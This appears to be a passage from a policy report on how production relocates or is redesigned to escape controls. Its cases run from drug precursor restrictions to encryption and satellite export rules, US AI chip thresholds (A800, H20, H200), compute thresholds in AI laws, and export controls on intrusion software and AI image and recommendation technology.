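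The critique also found that the team dated Mexico's restrictions inconsistently. In two papers the team used November 2005, when import limits began. In another it also counted January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act, and that earlier date coincided with a sharp change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation. He considers the team's results for American methamphetamine controls in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia independently reached similar ones.

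How long an effect lasts seems to depend on how easily production can move. Giommoni and colleagues estimate that disruption typically lasted 4 months to 2 years for methamphetamine, 2 to 5 years for heroin, and 1 to at least 7 years for cocaine. Methamphetamine can be made almost anywhere, while heroin and cocaine depend on crops that grow in particular regions, and fewer chemicals can replace the ones used to process them. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on three studies of cocaine and one of heroin. Some of the methamphetamine effects in the review also lasted longer than two years, including the fall in American use after the 2007 closure.

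None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl or any other synthetic opioid, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010. The review therefore provides little evidence on designer precursors, which have since come to dominate European seizures.

### Fentanyl: one move and one possible shortage

Until 2019, Americans could order fentanyl by post directly from sellers in China. Under pressure from the US government, China then banned making and selling fentanyl and its chemical relatives. Midgette and Reuter report that American seizures of fentanyl in the post fell by 93 per cent between the 2018 and 2020 fiscal years.

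The ban greatly reduced the fentanyl that Chinese sellers mailed to the United States. But production moved to Mexico, where manufacturers often used precursors from China, and the wholesale price of fentanyl in the United States kept falling. Midgette and Reuter saw no effect on the American market. They hesitate to credit the ban for a dip in overdose deaths in 2019, because an even stronger opioid largely disappeared that year.

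Deaths fell suddenly after 2023, however, and *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a January 2026 article in *Science* co-written by Reuter, examines why. Fatal overdoses from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by more than a third. According to a summary from the University of Maryland, fentanyl most likely became scarcer because of restrictions on precursors in China.

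Part of the evidence comes from the discussion site Reddit, where mentions of fentanyl shortages jumped in mid-2023, about when deaths began to fall. Deaths also started to fall around the same time in Canada, which has relied more on public health measures such as supervised drug use sites. Jonathan Caulkins, another co-author, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the parallel was "really striking" given how much the two countries' policies differ. A shared cause abroad would explain the parallel well.

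A shortage is not the only explanation for the fall in deaths. In 2024 Midgette and Reuter warned that deaths might fall simply because so many of the people exposed to fentanyl had already died, and that could have happened in both countries at once. The trade data do not obviously point to a shortage either. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that the total volume of shipments has been broadly stable since 2020, while the companies, intermediary countries and types of chemical have all changed. Stable totals could still hide a shortage of the chemicals that matter.

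If the *Science* article is right, controls at the source of the chemicals worked where the 2019 ban on the finished drug had not. By the end of 2024, the effect had lasted about 18 months, long enough to save tens of thousands of lives. But methamphetamine markets have recovered from past disruptions after similar periods.

### How often ordinary crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have long asked a similar question about burglary and car theft. If a town puts cameras in one car park, thieves may move to the next one. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26 per cent of 574 observations. In 27 per cent they found the opposite: crime also fell in places or forms that the measure had not targeted. In the 13 studies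 that allowed them to compare amounts, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

Partial displacement is therefore the normal result, even for methamphetamine, where imports removed most but not all of the price effect. The share displaced was still high compared with street crime. A thief deterred from a car park may give up for the evening, and no customer is waiting for the stolen radio, but when a methamphetamine laboratory closes, its customers still want the drug and will pay another supplier. Evaluations of street crime also tend to look for displacement in nearby areas, and a study limited to the surrounding counties would have missed production moving to Mexico.

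### Encryption: development outside the United States

Legal industries can also relocate, and their moves are better documented. For much of the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American companies could sell strong products at home, but the mass-market software they exported generally had to use short keys that a determined attacker could break. Competitors in countries with looser rules did not face this limit.

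*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some American companies also developed products abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption firm, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired local programmers to develop products it could sell worldwide.

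In January 2000 the US government began allowing companies to export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. If the export rules had been the main reason for foreign development, the foreign share of products should have shrunk after this change, which makes a rough test possible. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States.

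The two surveys used different methods, so their totals are not comparable. But foreign products were still in the majority 16 years after the reform, which suggests that many of the 805 would have existed without the rules, since the mathematics was public and a small team could write the software. The rules clearly caused some moves, such as RSA's, and handicapped American sellers, but they probably explain much less of the foreign industry than the count of 805 might suggest.

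### Satellites without American parts

Satellites are much harder to build than encryption software, so one would expect their production to relocate more slowly. In March 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the US munitions list, amid concern that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Exporters then needed a State Department licence for satellites and many of their parts, even to sell to buyers in allied countries.

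The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space offered a satellite built without controlled American parts, so customers could launch it on Chinese rockets without American permission. This product is strong evidence that the US rules caused some of the shift, because replacing proven components is expensive and the selling point was avoiding those rules.

Market shares are weaker evidence. American industry groups often said that the US share of commercial satellite exports had fallen from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter a decade later. That comparison starts several years before the rule changed, so it includes any decline that was already under way. Demand for satellites also slumped after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares a lot.

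In January 2013, Congress gave the president power to loosen the rules, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. By then, European firms had spent more than a decade learning to do without American suppliers. The reform kept the ban on exports to China, so a customer who wanted a Chinese launch still had a reason to avoid American parts.

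## Technical limits and products designed to fall below them

European satellite makers needed years to replace American parts, but a company facing a numerical limit may only have to lower one of its product's specifications.

Such a limit is easy to check, and the regulator can tighten or relax the control by changing one figure. But a product's usefulness usually declines gradually as its performance falls, while the legal burden disappears as soon as the product drops below the limit. The most profitable product is therefore often one just below it, like the 29 per cent veltrine mixture.

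Limits also go out of date. In 1996 the US government required a licence to sell computers to civilian buyers in China or Russia if they could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 it had raised that limit to 190 billion, because ordinary business computers kept exceeding it.

### The 2022 limits and the A800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once:

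- **Processing.** It scored at least 4,800 on a scale that multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation.
- **Link speed.** It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different kind of operation. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and its score is 4,992 either way.

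The A100's link speed was exactly 600, so it needed a licence. But the rule covered only chips that met both the processing-power and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two. About a month after the rule came out, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 and a link speed of 400. In 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

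| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Change made for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Link speed cut by a third |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Link speed cut by more than half |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Processing cut by 85 per cent |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | None |

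The department had a sensible reason to look at link speed, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips waiting. But developers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and its technical report describes how its engineers restructured the model and set aside part of each chip to manage communication. The limit did make training harder for DeepSeek, but the company could compensate for much of it with extra engineering work.

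Officials told Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences, which gave it a head start. The A800 was available for about 11.5 of the 12.5 months before the department extended the controls to it. Chinese customers therefore had a legal alternative about 92 per cent of the time, worse than the 80 per cent in the veltrine example.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the test and restricted any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. The new test covered the A800 and H800 because Nvidia had not reduced their processing performance.

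The department also anticipated that a company might divide one large processor into several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, and sell them together. The new rule therefore set limits on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A chip that scores 2,500 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.25, so two such data-centre chips would each have needed a licence. Milder controls covered data-centre chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

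Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below both tiers. Nvidia did the same with its gaming products. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, and a Chinese version with 11 per cent fewer processing cores scored about 4,700.

This time Nvidia had to give up most of the chip's processing power, so the revised limit was much more effective than the old one for training. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory for every fragment of a word it produces. If a model takes up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read it 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, which limits how fast each can write a single answer.

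That strength became more valuable from late 2024, as developers increasingly trained models by having them write out long chains of reasoning and rewarding the successful ones. Much of the work in this kind of training is generating text, which the H20 does well. The 2023 limit suited the older way of training better, so the H20 is a case of definitional drift as well as reformulation.

The government was slow to respond, partly because it wanted both to restrict China's access to AI chips and to let American companies keep selling them there. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit while still enabling AI, the department would control it the next day. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that she also said that month that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips"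 such as the H20. The H20 stayed free of the licence requirement for another 16 months.

### Licensing decisions since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by telling Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence. It reversed that decision in July and then, as Becher recounts, announced a 15 per cent fee on the sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has almost seven times the processing power of the H20.

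The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the new limits. Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, from Nvidia's rival AMD, scores about 20,900, so the government evidently chose the 21,000 limit to fit chips that already existed.

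Several of the conditions make it hard to design a chip for this limit. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip sold only in China could not be shipped at all. The exporter has to explain any change in specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. Nvidia could lower a link speed in weeks, but creating an American market for a deliberately weakened chip would be harder. These conditions apply only to chips that need a licence, so a company can still gain by designing one that doesn't.

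Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the government approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped".

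Far fewer seem to have arrived, because the Chinese government restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

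Also in November, the US government set a limit for whole data centres as part of its new rule on remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides companies based in China or certain other countries with chips whose processing scores add up to more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together to stop operators from dividing the work among small sites. Morrison Foerster is already advising operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to these customers from the rest.

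A limit on the size of a data centre does more to slow a customer's training of a model than to prevent it. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or roughly 57 days on its 2,048 chips. A customer with 760 H200s could do the same work in about five months. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the rule has had little time to affect anyone.

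### What happened to China's computing power

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Even the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would not close that gap. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the 600,000 chips amount to 600,000 "H100-equivalents", a common unit of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so a count of the chips in China understates what they can use.

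They also obtain smuggled chips. A federal case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s became public in December 2025, on the same day Trump announced legal H200 sales, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. Court cases, like drug seizures, reveal only the smuggling that investigators find. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all of those were H100s, they would have matched the processing power of about 935,000 H20s. Smuggling on that scale would undo a good part of the 2023 revision's effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smuggling was going on when senators questioned him about it in December 2026, according to PBS News.

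Domestic production has grown, but from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chips then scored roughly 12,000 each, about five times the H20's score, so the limits on Nvidia's exports had created room for a Chinese competitor with a more powerful product. However, some of Huawei's early supply came from abroad. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside one of its AI chips. Washington has since tightened the rules for foreign chip factories and, in December 2024, restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. These controls on inputs may hold Huawei back more than any limit on finished chips.

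Chinese developers have described computing power as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. A year later, DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had narrower world knowledge because it was trained with less compute than the leading American models. DeepSeek was promoting the model, so this admission is less likely to be an excuse for a weak product. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research.

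### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters of the controls wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead. The developers' statements and the small size of Chinese data centres suggest that the controls partly worked. The clearest sign may be the chips in Hong Kong, since Chinese companies would hardly have ordered hundreds of thousands of H200s, a 2023 design, if they could buy enough good chips at home.

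The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in April 2026 that to concede China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia stood to gain a lot of money from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip and rewrite their software for it. The controls gave them a reason, and each reversal in Washington made American supply look less dependable.

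China already had a policy of making its own chips before the controls, and its government set up a large national fund for the industry in 2014, so some switching to Chinese chips would have happened anyway. The controls most likely sped it up by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

The two views are compatible, since a control can cause a shortage now and create a competitor later, and both effects seem to be present. When Washington offered much better chips in 2026, Beijing kept most of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology. Similarly, relaxing the American rules on satellites did not bring the old market back. Beijing's decision also complicates the evidence, because it is partly responsible for the shortage of chips in China in late 2026. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have had without the controls, so the time gained is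 uncertain. The controls probably gained less time than they would have if the 2022 rule had covered the A800 and H800.

### Limits on training compute

Some AI laws apply a numerical limit to the model instead of the chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the limit at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as original training. New York has adopted a similar law. The 10^26 limit comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.

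Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed limit covers less and less of what its authors were worried about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

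10^26 / 6^t

An earlier paper that Ho co-wrote in 2024 put the improvement nearer to threefold, so the table gives both rates.

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that just reaches California's limit today drops below the EU's limit in about 15 months. At the threefold rate, this takes about 25 months, which still leaves lawmakers little time.

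The new American limit on data centres weakens over time by the same arithmetic. Chips with a combined score of 12 million can perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, too few for a capability that takes 10^26 today. Two years later, when the same capability takes only 2.8 × 10^24, the same data centre could produce it in about three and a half months.

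A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up, but at the sixfold rate it would fall to about 7.7 × 10^22 after four years. That is below the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the rule would then cover a large number of ordinary developers. The sixfold figure is also an average across many tests, and the requirements for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or slower.

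This erosion would matter less if the aim were only to cover the most advanced models of the day. Companies usually use efficiency gains to build stronger models, so the newest ones might stay above the limit. In March 2025, Anthropic said that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not reach 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

That expectation was only partly right. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

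Some of the world's most capable models are therefore below the limit that California and New York set to identify such models. Unlike Nvidia with the H20, Anthropic does not appear to have designed them to avoid the law. The company simply became more efficient. Many of them probably still exceed the EU's limit, though Anthropic has not published exact figures.

Some duties in California's law apply to the company, so a developer can't always avoid them by keeping a new model below the limit. A developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, and if its revenue is over $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the limit. A company that never crosses the limit has neither duty, however capable its models are. The erosion of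 compute limits is also a problem for treaty proposals that depend on monitoring large concentrations of chips, as backslashN notes.

### The control on model weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States looked set to apply the 10^26 limit to exports of models too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

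The control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models were exempt because an export licence is pointless for a file that anyone can download. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved, and fewer still as efficiency increased.

The control was never tested, because in May 2025, around the date when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and allied governments. The government formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. By then, going by Kaplan's statement, the control would not have applied to most of the Claude models released that year.

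### Compute limits as a first filter

Supporters of compute limits know that the limits are crude. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls them a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but no one can test its abilities until there is something to test. Tests also find only the dangers that testers look for. To deal with rising efficiency, the paper suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The Commission can already change the EU's limit without a new act of parliament.

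Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) are more critical, arguing in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that lawmakers end up with measures such as compute because general-purpose models have little else in common. They say these measures are easy to define but often poor proxies for harm. A model's training compute is the same whether it writes children's stories or helps decide who gets a loan. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate how people use AI and rely on technical proxies sparingly.

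The criticism is strongest against a limit that decides on its own what is legal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using compute more modestly, as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. If exceeding the limit leads only to tests and paperwork, a regulator can set it low and accept some false alarms. The AI Act works roughly like this, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. A ban at the same level would also stop harmless models, so lawmakers would come under pressure to raise the limit, and it would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

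OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit based on it should go out of date less quickly. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, when a model learns to solve science problems and write code. A company could keep a model's loss above the limit and still make the model much more capable, just as Nvidia kept the H20's processing low and gave it faster memory.

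Any filter also misses models below its limit. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the limit. Officials must first find out that such a model exists and test what it can do.

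## Definitions that cover too much, too little or the wrong thing

Lawmakers usually have to describe software in words, by what it does, because one number can rarely capture it. Many useful programs do the same things as a few dangerous ones. Governments learned both lessons from a long attempt to control commercial spyware.

### "Intrusion software" in 2013

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, activists discovered that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with tools from Western companies. Campaigners pressed European governments to act (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list.

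The definition applied only to software designed or modified "to avoid detection" by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract data, change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it would follow instructions from outside. The drafters excluded a few products, such as debuggers and software for tracking lost devices.

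The control covered products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not the software itself, because the drafters were targeting the toolkits that vendors sell to police and intelligence agencies. It also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and "technology" in export law includes technical know-how.

The 2013 definition applied regardless of who was using the software or whether the computer's owner had agreed. A security company that tests a bank's defences at the bank's request needs software that can get past them, and the definition put that software in the same category as spyware.

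### The American draft of 2015

The United States proposed its version of the control in May 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for the US government's own purposes. The Bureau said the control included penetration testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their networks, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses and asked them for that information.

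Almost 300 comments arrived, and the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the official notice of a later rule, sorts the complaints into three groups. Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate. Many objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business. Others warned that the control on development technology could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

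The complaint about research was the most serious, because it meant that the rule could make computers less safe. Researchers might have needed licences to share details of the flaws they found, while criminals would have ignored the requirement. For example, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed one licence to send the details to Germany and another to discuss them with an Indian colleague at the next desk, since American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export.

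Some groups that had wanted spyware controls were unhappy too. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* warned that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research.

### What the later changes let out

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, and in March 2016 it said it would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the Wassenaar list. The other 40 members would not agree even to narrower wording that year. In December 2017 they accepted three changes.

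| Change in 2017 | What it let out |
|---|---|
| "Command and control" replaced the broader wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software | Security products that interact with such software without directing it |
| A new note excluded software that only provides basic updates and upgrades | Ordinary update systems, which also change programs on other people's devices |
| A new note excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" | Researchers reporting flaws, and security teams sharing information about an attack |

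The members kept the definition of intrusion software but narrowed the controls based on it. Hinck doubted that this would help makers of legitimate security tools whose work was neither disclosure nor incident response.

The United States published a new rule in October 2021 but delayed its start to March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision (Mohawk Global, *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March*). An exception in the rule lets companies export the controlled items to most countries without a licence. The exception is limited for government customers in certain countries and for private customers in a smaller group of countries. Exporters also can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. The exception therefore depends on who the user is and whether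 the system's owner consents, and the 2013 definition included neither condition.

The Bureau expected the impact to be "minimal", but *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the exception as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it helps with only a narrow subset of exports. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the control no longer covers most researchers, while a company whose product it still covers has to investigate its customers.

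The rule also covers too little, because American export rules do not apply to software published for anyone to use. A free tool can therefore be exempt while a private product with the same functions needs a licence.

The control has applied in Europe since 2015 and has had some effect on the companies it was meant for. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, so the company needed approval for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former executives of its competitor FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments continued after 2015. Italian officials had themselves granted Hacking Team's licence, and a better definition would not have stopped a sale that a government was willing to approve.

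### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 the United States introduced one of the first export controls written for a particular AI function, and its drafters took much more care to keep it narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export the software to any country except Canada. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the usual AI model for recognising images, to analyse geospatial images such as satellite pictures.

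The software also had to meet four conditions. It had to have a graphical interface in which users could pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples. It had to standardise the size, colour and rotation of those examples, train the network on them, and use the trained network to find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns to those of the examples.

A program was intrusion software if it did "any of the following", but the geospatial control applied only to software "having all of the following". When software must meet every condition, each added condition narrows the control. Suppose that 80 per cent of the programs that worried the government met any given condition, and that the four conditions were unrelated. Only 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would then meet all four. The real conditions overlapped, so the true share was probably higher. But the control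 would still have missed a program that analysts operated by typing commands, even if it was very good at finding tanks.

Companies still complained that the entry was too broad. SPIE, a professional society for optics, pointed out in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that the Bureau had not defined "geospatial imagery" or "rotational pattern". A cautious company could have read the entry to include the road images that cars collect for mapping. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, said the rule covered "widely available machine learning applications" with no connection to national security. Vague terms like these worry firms that want to obey the law, even when the entry's strict conditions leave gaps for everyone else.

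In October 2020, nine months after the control began, Google researchers published *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which introduced an image-recognition model that did not rely on convolutional networks but, with enough training data, matched or beat the best of them. Software for training the new kind of model would have been outside the entry's wording, even if it did the same job.

The control was temporary from the start. The Bureau could extend it for two more years while it sought agreement from the Wassenaar members, but the pandemic prevented them from meeting formally in 2020 and limited their discussions in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension expired on 6 January 2023. The regulation as it stood in June 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*,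 still contains the entry but shows no later extension, so the control appears to have lapsed after three years.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the licences that exporters requested, or an assessment of whether the control kept the software from anyone. The Bureau had expected no material rise in applications. SPIE noted that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement were already making progress with the technology, perhaps beyond what the entry described, so the control is unlikely to have had a large effect.

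### China's listing of recommendation technology

In August 2020 President Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. The Chinese government responded by adding several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports. One of them was technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis", which describes the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to transfer that system to a foreign buyer.

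This wording is far broader than the American entry on satellite images. It has no technical conditions and, read literally, covers the product suggestions in an ordinary online shop. It has also lasted longer, since the government kept it when revising the catalogue in December 2023.

The listing probably had a real effect, although the events of 2020 are poor evidence for it. ByteDance did not sell TikTok that year, but American courts had blocked Trump's orders, which President Biden later revoked. Better evidence came after Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. TikTok argued in court that the Chinese government would not allow the recommendation system to be part of a sale. In January 2026 a mostly American-owned joint venture took over parts of the US business, including retraining the algorithm on American users' data. Chinese officials had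 described the arrangement as a licence to use the algorithm, so ByteDance did not have to sell it outright. ByteDance also had strong commercial reasons to keep its most valuable technology, but the listing gave Beijing a formal say in the terms.

China's entry on recommendation systems could be vague and still work because officials wanted to control one transaction by one company within their reach. They did not need to use the definition to find unknown sellers. The listing could not stop foreign companies from building their own systems, and many had already done so.

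### The search for "emerging and foundational technologies"

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Act does not list these technologies, so officials have to decide which ones qualify.

That November the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on 14 categories of technology, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The AI category alone included computer vision, speech processing and language processing. A licence requirement for all computer vision would have covered phone cameras and the machines that check fruit for bruises. It would also have affected investors, because foreign investments in companies with these technologies can require a security review.

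The Bureau listed particular items rather than turning each of the 14 categories into a control. Members of Wassenaar or similar groups had already agreed on many of these items. The law firm Paul Hastings took the geospatial rule as a sign of this narrow approach. When the Bureau added quantum computers to its list in September 2024, it narrowed the broad term with numerical limits, covering only machines with certain combinations of size and error rate.

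In May 2022 the Bureau also stopped trying to separate "emerging" from "foundational" technologies, two years after asking the public how to define the latter. It began calling both "section 1758 technologies", after the relevant part of the Act. The old labels had not been very informative. The Bureau's 2020 notice on geospatial software did not describe it as an emerging technology, but the 2022 extension of the same entry did.

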